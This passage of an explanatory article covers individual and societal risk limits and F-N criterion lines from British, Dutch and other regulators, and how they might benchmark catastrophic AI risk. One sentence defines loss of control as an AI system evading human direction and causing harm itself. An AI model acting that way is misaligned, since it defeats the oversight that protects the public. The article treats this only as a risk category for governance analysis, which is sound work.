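# Societal risk criteria and F-N curves as benchmarks for catastrophic AI risk

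## What individual risk limits and F-N curves measure

A societal risk criterion is a limit on how often a hazardous activity may kill many people in one accident. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear stations, dams and airports use these criteria alongside individual risk limits, which cap the yearly chance that the activity kills any one person. They usually draw the societal criterion as a line on an F-N graph, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. In the 2020s, researchers on AI governance began to borrow these tools to state how large a risk of mass death from AI a society could tolerate.

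### Risk to one person, risk to many

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a person at a given place or in a given group. The result depends heavily on whom we choose. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses hang-gliding as an example. The national average risk of one in twenty million is uninformative because almost nobody hang-glides, so the useful figure is the risk to people who do.

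Dutch regulators of industrial sites calculate individual risk for an imagined average, unprotected person who stays at one spot all year, according to *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook from TU Delft. This makes individual risk a property of the location, so analysts can draw contours of equal risk around a plant, like the contours of equal height on a map.

Individual risk is the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that someone at a given spot dies if it happens. If a polder, a stretch of low land behind dikes, has a one in 10,000 chance of flooding each year, and a flood there kills one resident in ten, each resident's individual risk is one in 100,000 a year. A chemical or nuclear plant can fail in many ways, so the analyst repeats the calculation for each significant failure and adds up the results. Each calculation allows for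 how much material escapes, where the wind takes it and whether the person is indoors.

Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. The Dutch call it group risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on AI risk thresholds, traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to the engineer Chauncey Starr.

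A third quantity, expected deaths, is the average number of deaths per year. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's deaths times its annual frequency. If everyone in a group faces the same individual risk, expected deaths equal the size of the group times that risk. *Risk metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists this quantity as "potential loss of life".

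TU Delft's textbook uses a car to show that expected deaths can rise while individual risk stays the same. Suppose that technical failure in a car model causes a death with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year per car. A buyer may well accept that, since ordinary Dutch traffic already carries a risk of about 4×10⁻⁵. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, expected deaths are 0.01 a year, or one a century. If it sells 10 million, expected deaths are 100 a year, and the public may well be indignant.

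Consider­ation of a hypothetical village shows what these measures leave out. Its 1,000 people live next to a plant where a single explosion, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year, would kill everyone. Each villager's individual risk is 10⁻⁵, the same as that of a driver of one of those 1,000 cars, and expected deaths are 0.01 a year in both cases. But the cars kill one person about once a century, while the plant would kill all 1,000 villagers about once in 100,000 years. An F-N curve shows this difference, but individual risk and expected deaths do not.

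HSE thought that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident also disrupts a region, destroys industrial plant and raises the question of who was responsible. In principle, one could put a value on all these consequences and multiply it by the probability of the accident to get what HSE called the "detriment". HSE concluded that there were no agreed rules for calculating this, so it settled for stating the approximate annual chance of an accident at a given plant that kills about a given number of people. An F-N curve amounts to that statement repeated for every number of deaths. It leaves out injuries, political damage and financial loss, though one can draw a similar curve for financial loss.

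### Drawing and reading an F-N curve

A hypothetical site has three types of accident. One kills 2 people and has a frequency of 10⁻³ a year, another kills 20 at 10⁻⁴, and the third kills 200 at 10⁻⁶. On the F-N curve, F is the running total of these frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident. Only the third type kills 200 or more people, so F is 10⁻⁶ at N = 200. Two types kill 20 or more, so F is 1.01×10⁻⁴ at N = 20. All three kill 2 or more, so F is 1.101×10⁻³ at N = 2.

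| Deaths in the accident (N) | Frequency of this accident, per year | F: frequency of N or more deaths, per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 1.101×10⁻³ | 0.002 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01×10⁻⁴ | 0.002 |
| 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 |
| All accidents | | | 0.0042 |

The resulting curve is a staircase descending to the right. It stays at 1.101×10⁻³ up to 2 deaths, drops to 1.01×10⁻⁴ up to 20 deaths, then drops to 10⁻⁶ up to 200 deaths, where it ends. Both axes are logarithmic, so each gridline marks a factor of ten. On linear axes, the steps for the two rarer accidents would be close to the bottom of the graph and hard to read.

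To read the curve, pick a number of deaths and go up. At N = 10 the height is 1.01×10⁻⁴, so an accident that kills ten or more people happens about once in 9,900 years, even though no accident on the list kills exactly ten. The commonest slip is to take the height at 20 for the frequency of the 20-death accident, when it also includes everything worse. (F is a frequency and individual risk a probability, but for events this rare the two numbers are practically equal.)

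The invented site has 0.0042 expected deaths a year, or one death about every 240 years on average. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that the expected number of deaths a year equals the area under the curve. For this site, the area is (2 × 1.101×10⁻³) + (18 × 1.01×10⁻⁴) + (180 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.0042. This is true only on linear axes. The 200-death accident takes up a large part of the width on logarithmic axes, even though it contributes less than 5% of the expected deaths.

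Engineers have used such curves to argue that a project is safe enough. TU Delft describes a petrochemical storage facility in Tokyo Bay whose tanks stood on soft ground in an earthquake zone. The project team plotted the site's risk alongside that of other engineering works around the world to persuade the regulator that the design was adequate. The argument holds only if society has accepted the risk of what it has already built.

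### Criterion lines and the three regions

A criterion line marks the limit that a hazard's F-N curve should stay below. Its formula is F = C/N^α, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line must pass through an anchor point, a chosen number of deaths and frequency, which sets its height, C. The slope, α, sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. With a slope of 1, events that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of 2, a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse. Some regulators also cut the line off at a maximum number of deaths or a minimum frequency.

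Suppose a regulator draws a limit line through a frequency of 10⁻² a year at one death (an invented, lax figure). The stepped F-N curve comes closest to the line at the right-hand end of each step, so those are the points to check.

| Deaths (N) | The invented site's F | Limit at slope 1 | Limit at slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.101×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻³ | 2.5×10⁻³ |
| 20 | 1.01×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁵ |
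| 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁷ |

The site meets a limit line of slope 1 at every N, but it exceeds a line of slope 2 through the same anchor point by a factor of about four at both 20 and 200 deaths. The choice of slope matters more the further N is from the anchor point.

The British regulator HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions rather than setting a single pass-or-fail limit. HSE rules out intolerable risks whatever the benefits, save in exceptional cases. A tolerable risk may continue if the operator has reduced it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is so low that HSE normally requires no further action; for one person's risk of death, HSE puts the upper edge of this region at one in a million a year. *Societal risk criteria*,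 a guide by the consultancy Risktec, shows how two criterion lines separate the three regions on an F-N graph.

HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. The framework remains current. In June 2025 HSE was moving it to web pages and said it did not intend to change the principles.

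### From industrial accidents to AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass deaths, up to human extinction, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon or to attack critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that an AI system evades human direction and causes the harm itself.

Laws and papers set very different thresholds for catastrophe. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced models, set theirs at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as its example, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for harms that affect roughly a tenth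 of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Because 50 and 800 million differ by a factor of more than ten million, a single tolerable frequency for "catastrophe" would mean very little. A criterion line suits this range better because it assigns a frequency to every number of deaths.

People who want numerical limits for AI have looked to industries that already have them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) credits part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation to formal risk management built around models of possible accidents. Risk limits also gained political support at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

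A threshold meant to limit risk must specify both the severity of a harm and its likelihood. A rule against models that could contribute to a million deaths sets no likelihood, so it would forbid nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on how one reads "could". Capping a probability at one in a million without specifying the harm doesn't limit risk either, because it's unclear which outcome the cap applies to.

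In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the term "risk threshold" only for a limit that specifies both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They list the F-N graph as one way to display such limits.

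AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes these as the usual practice. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, and the developer must add safeguards if its model reaches that threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from one developer's framework: the ability to spread the means of creating a new threat as severe as the most dangerous class of biological agents, which "could cause millions of deaths". This example gives a rough number of deaths (N) but no frequency (F). The assessment scored the framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability.

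The companies have a decent reason to prefer capability thresholds. A developer can test what a model does, but the probability that someone will kill a million people with it also depends on who has access, what they want and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the latter. Somebody must still choose the risk threshold, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable.

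### A million deaths, or eight billion

If the limit on one person's risk of death is one in a million per year, what is the limit on the yearly probability of an event that kills a million people, or eight billion?

If AI killed everyone at once, each person's individual risk from it would equal the probability of that event. An individual limit of one in a million a year, applied alone, would therefore allow a one-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths a year.

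A criterion line anchored at one death with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year leads to far smaller numbers. At slope 1, the line permits a million deaths at 10⁻¹² a year and eight billion at 1.25×10⁻¹⁶. At slope 2, the figures are 10⁻¹⁸ and about 1.6×10⁻²⁶. The anchor is disputable, because an individual limit protects one particular person, while the point N = 1 covers the death of anyone. If a plant's 10,000 neighbours each run a risk of one in a million a year, and its accidents kill one person at a time, the plant exceeds the anchor frequency by a factor of 10,000.

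Frequencies this low can still matter if an accident would kill enough people. If the invented site had a fourth possible accident that would kill eight billion people, with a frequency of 10⁻¹² a year, its expected deaths would nearly triple, from 0.0042 to 0.0122 a year.

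## The limits in force: one in a million, and the Dutch and UK lines

British and Dutch regulators both use a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for an individual, but for different purposes. In the Netherlands it is a limit on the risk that a hazardous plant may impose on people in nearby homes. In the UK it is the level below which the regulator normally stops asking for improvements, and the limit for the public is a hundred times higher, at one in 10,000. The two countries differ more on accidents that kill many people. The British line allows accidents that kill ten or more people 100 times as often as the Dutch line does, and those that kill 1,000 or more 10,000 times as often.

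### Where one in a million comes from

HSE based the British figures on risks that people already ran. In its 1988 nuclear document, revised in 1992, it found that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accepted a risk of death of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE therefore made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers, and reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. That gave 1 in 10,000, which was also the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

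For the lower boundary, HSE looked for a level of risk that doesn't worry people or change how they behave. The risk of electrocution at home was about one in a million a year, and people still used electricity. In 2001 HSE added a comparison with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra risk of one in a million a year is a ten-thousandth of that.

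The weak point of this argument is that people choose to have electricity and benefit from it directly. The engineer Chauncey Starr concluded in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, according to the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey of risk limits by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. If Starr was right, a risk that people accept from electricity at home could be far too high for a plant they did not choose. HSE partly addressed this objection by calling one in a million broadly acceptable only where there is a benefit to gain and the operator takes proper precautions.

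Dutch policymakers based their limit on children between about 10 and 14, the age group with the lowest natural death rate, who had a risk of dying of about 1 in 10,000 a year. They decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to that risk, which gives a limit of one in a million a year. The 1% was a judgement, and a choice of 0.1% would have given one in ten million. Everyone gets the same limit, though it is a much smaller proportional addition for older people. A British man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance of dying within a year when HSE wrote, so an extra one in a million would have raised his risk by less than a hundredth of one per cent.

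The Dutch figure has legal force. The Federal Railroad Administration survey lists it as an environmental quality requirement in the decree on external safety (the safety of people outside a plant's boundary). HSE calls its own figures guidelines and says they are "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". British law requires operators to reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so an operator whose risk is well below 1 in 10,000 may still have to reduce it further.

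The British upper limits seldom affect decisions in practice. Construction workers' average risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers, and HSE wrote that the limits "rarely bite". The inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point had argued for a stricter public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because designers could broadly achieve it, but kept the limit for large industrial plants in general at 1 in 10,000.

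The gap between the two countries is smaller for new housing near an existing plant. HSE advises against significant housing developments where the individual risk is above ten in a million a year, raises no safety objection below one in a million, and examines the cases in between more closely. It can be stricter here because refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, whereas altering a working plant may cost a great deal. A housing project with a risk of five in a million would fail the Dutch limit, while in Britain HSE would examine it more closely.

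### How many people are exposed

An individual limit does not depend on how many people run the risk, and extra neighbours can even make a site look safer. The invented site from the previous section, whose three accidents kill 2, 20 and 200 people, has 0.0042 expected deaths a year. If 1,000 neighbours share that risk equally, each has an individual risk of 4.2×10⁻⁶, which is above the Dutch limit. If the site has 10,000 neighbours instead and its accidents kill the same numbers of people, each neighbour's risk is 4.2×10⁻⁷ and the site passes.

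Defenders of individual limits reply that these limits are meant to stop a few people from bearing too much risk for everybody else's benefit. HSE says its rule for the upper region is based on equity, and that considerations of utility take over lower down. The Federal Railroad Administration survey gives the example of an oil pipeline that avoids cities but passes close to one small community. The societal risk may be low because few people live along the route, even though those few face an unacceptably high individual risk. A regulator that applied only a societal criterion would approve the pipeline. The survey recommends requiring projects to meet both individual and societal criteria.

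This is a good defence of having two limits, but it doesn't support using one in a million alone. Anyone who applies that figure from industrial safety to AI without a societal criterion leaves out the limit that deals with mass deaths.

Regulators also make up for the gap in less formal ways. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at much greater risk than the average. HSE's planning advice also takes into account how many people are present and how vulnerable they are. The Federal Railroad Administration survey describes three zones around a British chemical plant. The outermost zone ends where the yearly risk of receiving a dangerous dose or worse is about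 3×10⁻⁷. HSE advises against houses in the inner zone, against schools in the inner and middle zones, and against large sports stadiums in all three.

### The Dutch line

The Dutch line came out of a debate about explosions near people's homes. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history covering 1970 to 1990, describes a public argument in 1975 over whether to let liquefied natural gas tankers into Rotterdam harbour. Some projections had a gas cloud exploding with the force of an atomic bomb, which created a demand for more sober estimates. Explosions at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, in 1974 and in Beek, in the Netherlands, in 1975 had also done far more damage than experts expected. The Netherlands is small and its industry is close to its towns, so planners needed to know how far apart to keep them.

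The Netherlands already had experience of setting limits on probability. Before 1953, the government built dikes slightly higher than the last flood. After a flood that year killed more than 1,800 people, it began to set dike heights by probability, and settled on a maximum chance of 10⁻⁴ a year that the water would reach the top.

The consultancy Cremer and Warner then calculated the risks to people living near the Rotterdam chemical industry, following a British study of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. In 1983 TNO, a Dutch research organisation, published a study of liquefied petroleum gas, which fuelled many Dutch cars. In its worst scenario, a pressurised tank bursts, the liquid boils almost instantly and the vapour burns as a fireball. TNO reported the expected number of deaths, the individual risk at each location and the group risk. It did not address whether the public should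 accept these risks, because it regarded its work as purely technical. A 2004 decree on the external safety of industrial sites based its criteria on TNO's measures of individual and group risk.

The criterion line for group risk is F = 10⁻³/N², starting at ten deaths. It allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more once in ten million years, and one with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. It counts only deaths outside the site. The slope of 2 expresses an aversion to large accidents, which critics dispute. The line does not restrict accidents with fewer than ten deaths, so only the individual limit protects people from those.

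The Federal Railroad Administration survey presents this line as the maximum acceptable frequency. In Dutch law, the limit for individual risk was binding, but this line for group risk was only an "orientation value", a reference against which the authorities had to compare a site. Under the 2004 decree, an authority that granted a permit or approved a land-use plan had to account for the group risk in its decision. It had to consider, among other things, whether people could escape and whether the emergency services could cope. It could approve a site above the line if it gave adequate reasons, and it had to explain its decision even when the site was below the line.

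The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, replaced this system. It kept one in a million as the limit for homes and other vulnerable buildings. For group risk, it puts less emphasis on the calculated curve and more on "attention areas" around a hazard, where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors unless they have extra protection. Inside these areas, a municipality must take account of the chance that ten or more people die, and it can keep vulnerable buildings out or require stronger ones. It may still calculate an F-N curve and compare it with the old line, F = 10⁻³/N², but national rules no longer make that comparison central to the decision. The line was never a strict limit in the 2004 decree and now matters less than it did, so citing it as the Dutch limit is misleading.

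A hard limit of one in a million also requires everyone to calculate risk the same way. Two analysts who assume different failure rates for the same tank may put a house on opposite sides of the contour. The Dutch dealt with this by publishing standard methods and, according to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, by allowing only one computer program for land-use calculations. This makes the results consistent but not necessarily right, and as late as 2010 the government's advisory council on hazardous substances criticised the official software.

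### The UK criterion and the line through it

Britain's official societal criterion is a single point. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. This applies to one "major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant a company runs at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

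The point comes from Canvey Island, where oil and chemical installations stood near a large residential population. HSE had studied the likelihood of a major accident there, and the operators made improvements. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE then generalised from that decision, so the British criterion is based on what one government was prepared to tolerate at one place where the plants already existed.

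HSE's two documents describe that risk differently. The nuclear document says the improvements reduced the chance of an accident "capable of causing more than 1500 casualties" to about 1 in 5,000 a year, by HSE's calculation. The 2001 document gives the same frequency for 50 deaths. Both could be true, since casualties include the injured. But if most of the 1,500 would have died, the government accepted a much larger risk than the criterion suggests.

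Drawing a line through HSE's point requires choosing a slope. HSE referred readers to another publication for ways to extend the criterion to other numbers of deaths. Analysts usually choose a slope of 1. Multiplying 50 deaths by 1/5,000 gives 0.01, so the line is F = 10⁻²/N. It allows ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years and 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. A slope of 2 through the same point gives F = 0.5/N², which allows 1,000 or more deaths only once in two million years, a limit 20 times stricter.

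The lower British line, below which societal risk is broadly acceptable, is also a convention for industrial sites. HSE's 2001 criterion for multiple deaths covers only the limit of tolerability. Analysts often put the lower line 100 times lower than the upper one, at F = 10⁻⁴/N. The Federal Railroad Administration survey gives the same formula as the boundary of negligible risk in a separate British scheme that a government advisory committee developed for the transport of dangerous goods.

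That scheme's upper line is F = 10⁻¹/N, which permits 500 deaths at a frequency of once in 5,000 years, ten times as many as the criterion for industrial sites. Yet HSE writes that the same committee endorsed the Canvey limit for transport. So the Canvey decision seems to have been used to support two lines that differ by a factor of ten.

| Part of the British system | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
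| Upper limit for a member of the public | 10⁻⁴ a year | Official guideline |
| Boundary of broadly acceptable individual risk | 10⁻⁶ a year | Official guideline |
| Intolerable frequency of 50 or more deaths | Above 2×10⁻⁴ a year | Official guideline |
| Upper societal line for industrial sites | F = 10⁻²/N | Convention, with slope 1 through the official point |
| Lower societal line for industrial sites | F = 10⁻⁴/N | Convention |

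HSE compared the risk at Canvey with other risks that Britain lived with. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance that a freak tide would overtop it below 1 in 1,000 a year. The predicted chance of an air crash in the UK that killed 500 or more people was also about 1 in 1,000 a year. The line F = 10⁻²/N would allow a site to have an accident that large only once in 50,000 years, so the risk from aviation was fifty times higher than the line allows. The two figures may still be consistent, because the aviation figure covers every flight over the country and the line covers one site. HSE also thought that society could reasonably demand a lower risk where it had some choice about accepting the hazard, as it did with nuclear power.

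### The three-accident site under both lines

The invented site shows how much depends on the choice of country.

| Deaths (N) | The site's F | UK line, 10⁻²/N | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | Site's F divided by Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.101×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻³ | Does not apply | |
| 20 | 1.01×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁶ | 40 |
| 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁸ | 40 |

The UK line is the lax limit of slope 1 from the previous section, and the site met it at every N. In Britain the operator would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In the Netherlands the site would exceed the orientation value by a factor of about 40 at both 20 and 200 deaths, and an authority would have found that hard to justify.

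To get under the Dutch line, the operator would have to make both the 20-death and 200-death accidents about forty times rarer. Expected deaths would fall from 0.0042 to about 0.0021 a year, nearly all from the accident that kills two people, which the Dutch line does not cover. An operator with a fixed safety budget might therefore save more lives by working on that accident first, if it were cheaper to prevent, but the site would still fail the Dutch test.

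### Limits in other countries

The limits in other regimes are spread widely around these two. The table shows upper limits for societal risk from the Federal Railroad Administration survey, plus the conventional formula for British industrial sites.

| Regime | Upper line | Limit at 10 deaths, per year | Limit at 1,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 10⁻¹/N | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
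| UK, industrial sites | 10⁻²/N | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| NFPA 59A, a US standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Belgium, industrial sites | 10⁻²/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Switzerland, industrial sites and road tunnels | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

The strictest and laxest limits differ by a factor of 1,000 at ten deaths and 100,000 at 1,000 deaths. The survey's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for 1,000 deaths is the Swiss boundary for negligible risk, not a limit. Some regimes, including those in Hong Kong and Belgium, also allow no risk of accidents that could kill more than 1,000 people.

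Some of the spread arises because the lines apply to different units. The British transport line covers all the risk to a community beside a road, railway or port. The Swiss line covers a single industrial site or 100 metres of road tunnel, and Dutch transport rules set a limit per kilometre of route. If every 100-metre section of a ten-kilometre tunnel were exactly at the Swiss limit, the whole tunnel would have a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year for 1,000 or more deaths, a hundred times the figure in the table.

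Ehrhart and colleagues object to dividing risk by distance. Of two rail routes with the same expected deaths, the longer could pass and the shorter fail, because the longer one has a lower risk per kilometre, and a company could pass the test by taking a detour. For natural gas on American railways, they recommend applying the line F = 10⁻³/N to the whole route, with risks below 10⁻⁵/N acceptable without further argument. They chose these figures partly because the figures are in the middle of the range and partly because a committee of experts had already agreed on them. They acknowledge that no calculation can determine what is acceptable.

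Limits on individual risk vary too. One in a million is the limit for homes in the Netherlands and the Australian state of New South Wales, and at the edge of residential areas in Belgium. Hong Kong allows ten times as much. New South Wales sets a limit half as high for schools and hospitals as for homes, and one fifty times higher for industrial land than for homes. Like the British, the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, treats a risk below one in a million as negligible. It applies this level to passengers and people on shore, for whom it sets the maximum at 1 in 10,000.

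In American regulation of cancer risks, "one in a million" can refer to the risk over a lifetime rather than a year. The survey lists a limit of 1.4×10⁻⁸ a year for various Environmental Protection Agency and Food and Drug Administration rules, which is one in a million spread over a 70-year lifetime. Someone who quotes a limit of one in a million without stating the period may therefore be wrong by a factor of 70.

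France uses a grid rather than a criterion line for land-use planning. Planners assign each possible accident to one of five classes of frequency and one of five classes of severity. They define severity by the number of people exposed to potentially lethal effects. For a new site, an accident in the worst class of severity is unacceptable even in the rarest class of frequency. An existing site may keep up to five such accident scenarios across the grid's borderline cells, provided the operator has taken all available measures to reduce the risk.

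The consultancy DNV GL asked 232 experts and representatives of government and industry whether Europe could have common risk criteria for the transport of dangerous goods. It found no consistent practice among the EU's members. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, DNV GL proposed a common approach but recommended treating the criteria as guidelines, because countries regulate risk differently. Since there is no single industrial standard, researchers who want a benchmark for AI have to say which country's line they are using and why.

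### The US nuclear safety goals

In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby nuclear power plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Americans' risk of dying in an accident was then about 5×10⁻⁴ a year, so the goal comes to 5×10⁻⁷ a year, according to the Federal Railroad Administration survey.

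This is close to the Dutch figure, and the method is similar. The Dutch took 1% of a low death rate and the Americans took 0.1% of a higher one. Both fractions are matters of judgement. An advantage of using a percentage is that the goal can change with the background risk. If fatal accidents became half as common, the same rule would give a goal of 2.5×10⁻⁷. The weakness, as with any individual limit, is that the goal doesn't depend on how many people live near the plant.

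The NRC stated its goal for society as a whole in words, without drawing a line of frequency against deaths. The risks of nuclear power should be comparable to or less than those of viable competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The comparison makes sense for electricity because a coal plant supplies the same product as a nuclear one. It would be harder to apply to an AI system that does things no other technology can do.

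Regulators rarely wait for deaths before judging whether a reactor meets such a goal. The NRC also has an objective that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years at a site. Finland and France set a stricter legal limit of once in 100,000 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, but engineers can estimate its frequency with fewer assumptions than they need to estimate the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators as an unusual case of using risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

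American aviation rules also limit failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Koessler and colleagues quote the limit as one in a billion per flight-hour. It is the same whether a plane has 20 seats or 500. Because it applies per flight-hour, the number of accidents it allows grows with traffic. If such failures happened exactly at the limit, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would average one every century, and a fleet that flew ten times as much would average one every decade.

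## Choosing the slope: should one large disaster count for more than many small ones?

The American limit on catastrophic aircraft failures does not depend on how many people are on board, so it would have a slope of zero on an F-N graph. The crash of a 500-seat plane can kill 25 times as many people as the crash of a 20-seat plane, so a slope of 1 would require it to be 25 times rarer, and a slope of 2 would require it to be 625 times rarer.

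A regulator's choice of slope determines how much more heavily an accident counts as its death toll rises. At slope 1, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. At slope 2, it counts the same as 10,000 single-death accidents.

### What each slope allows

Expected deaths equal the area under the F-N curve, which is the sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on up to the largest possible accident. A hazard has the most expected deaths that a criterion line allows when its curve lies exactly on the line at every N.

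For the conventional British line, F = 10⁻²/N, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). If the largest possible accident kills 1,000 people, the series comes to about 7.5, so the line allows 0.075 expected deaths a year. Each further factor of ten in the largest accident adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year, so the total has no upper limit.

For the Dutch line, F = 10⁻³/N², the sum is 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...). This series converges to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the line never allows more than about 0.0016 expected deaths a year, however large the largest accident. (The Dutch line really starts at ten deaths, and this calculation extends it down to one.)

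| Largest accident | Expected deaths a year allowed by F = 10⁻²/N | Expected deaths a year allowed by F = 10⁻³/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 0.075 | 0.0016 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.144 | 0.0016 |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.234 | 0.0016 |

The British line allows accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people to cause about as many deaths in the long run as accidents that kill between 10 and 100. The Dutch line allows them to cause only about a tenth as many.

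*F-N Criterion lines*, by the risk consultant Niels Peter Høj, translates the slope into money. For a hazard with only one type of accident, staying below a line of slope α means keeping F × N^α below a fixed number, so the slope is an exponent on the number of deaths. Suppose preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. An accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as a loss of 7 billion francs at slope 1 and 7 trillion at slope 2, or 7 billion per death at the steeper slope.

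The difference of nearly 7 trillion francs is the implied cost of the accident's consequences other than deaths. Høj finds this hard to believe, since the world produces less than 100 trillion francs' worth of goods and services a year. At slope 3, the implied cost would be 7,000 trillion francs. He recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and adding them to the analysis, instead of using the slope to account for them.

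### The case for a slope above 1

Supporters of a steeper slope think large accidents do have such consequences. Disasters frighten people who were nowhere near them and damage trust in the operator, the regulator and every similar plant, which may have to close or make expensive changes. The textbook chapter *Flood risk evaluation* gives public aversion to large numbers of deaths as the motive for a slope of 2. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept a much greater total impact from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones.

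A community may also be unable to recover from a large accident. If a village of 1,000 people loses one resident a century, the others can look after the family and carry on. If an explosion kills 900 of them at once, the survivors probably lose their school, their employers and most of the people who would have helped them.

A large enough disaster can destroy the institutions that normally limit the harm to survivors. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), an economic review, gives several examples. A company that causes a big enough accident may go bankrupt before it can compensate the victims. The courts would probably not function after a large asteroid collision, and the Maldives could not fully insure against the sinking of their islands.

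The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three hypothetical environmental problems. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the third, because he thinks losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200.

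The table compares the three problems under different exponents. Each figure is the number of deaths raised to the exponent, then multiplied by the probability. The exponent of 0.84 comes from an experiment on road accidents, described below.

| Problem | Exponent 0.84 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | 86 | 200 | 40,000 |
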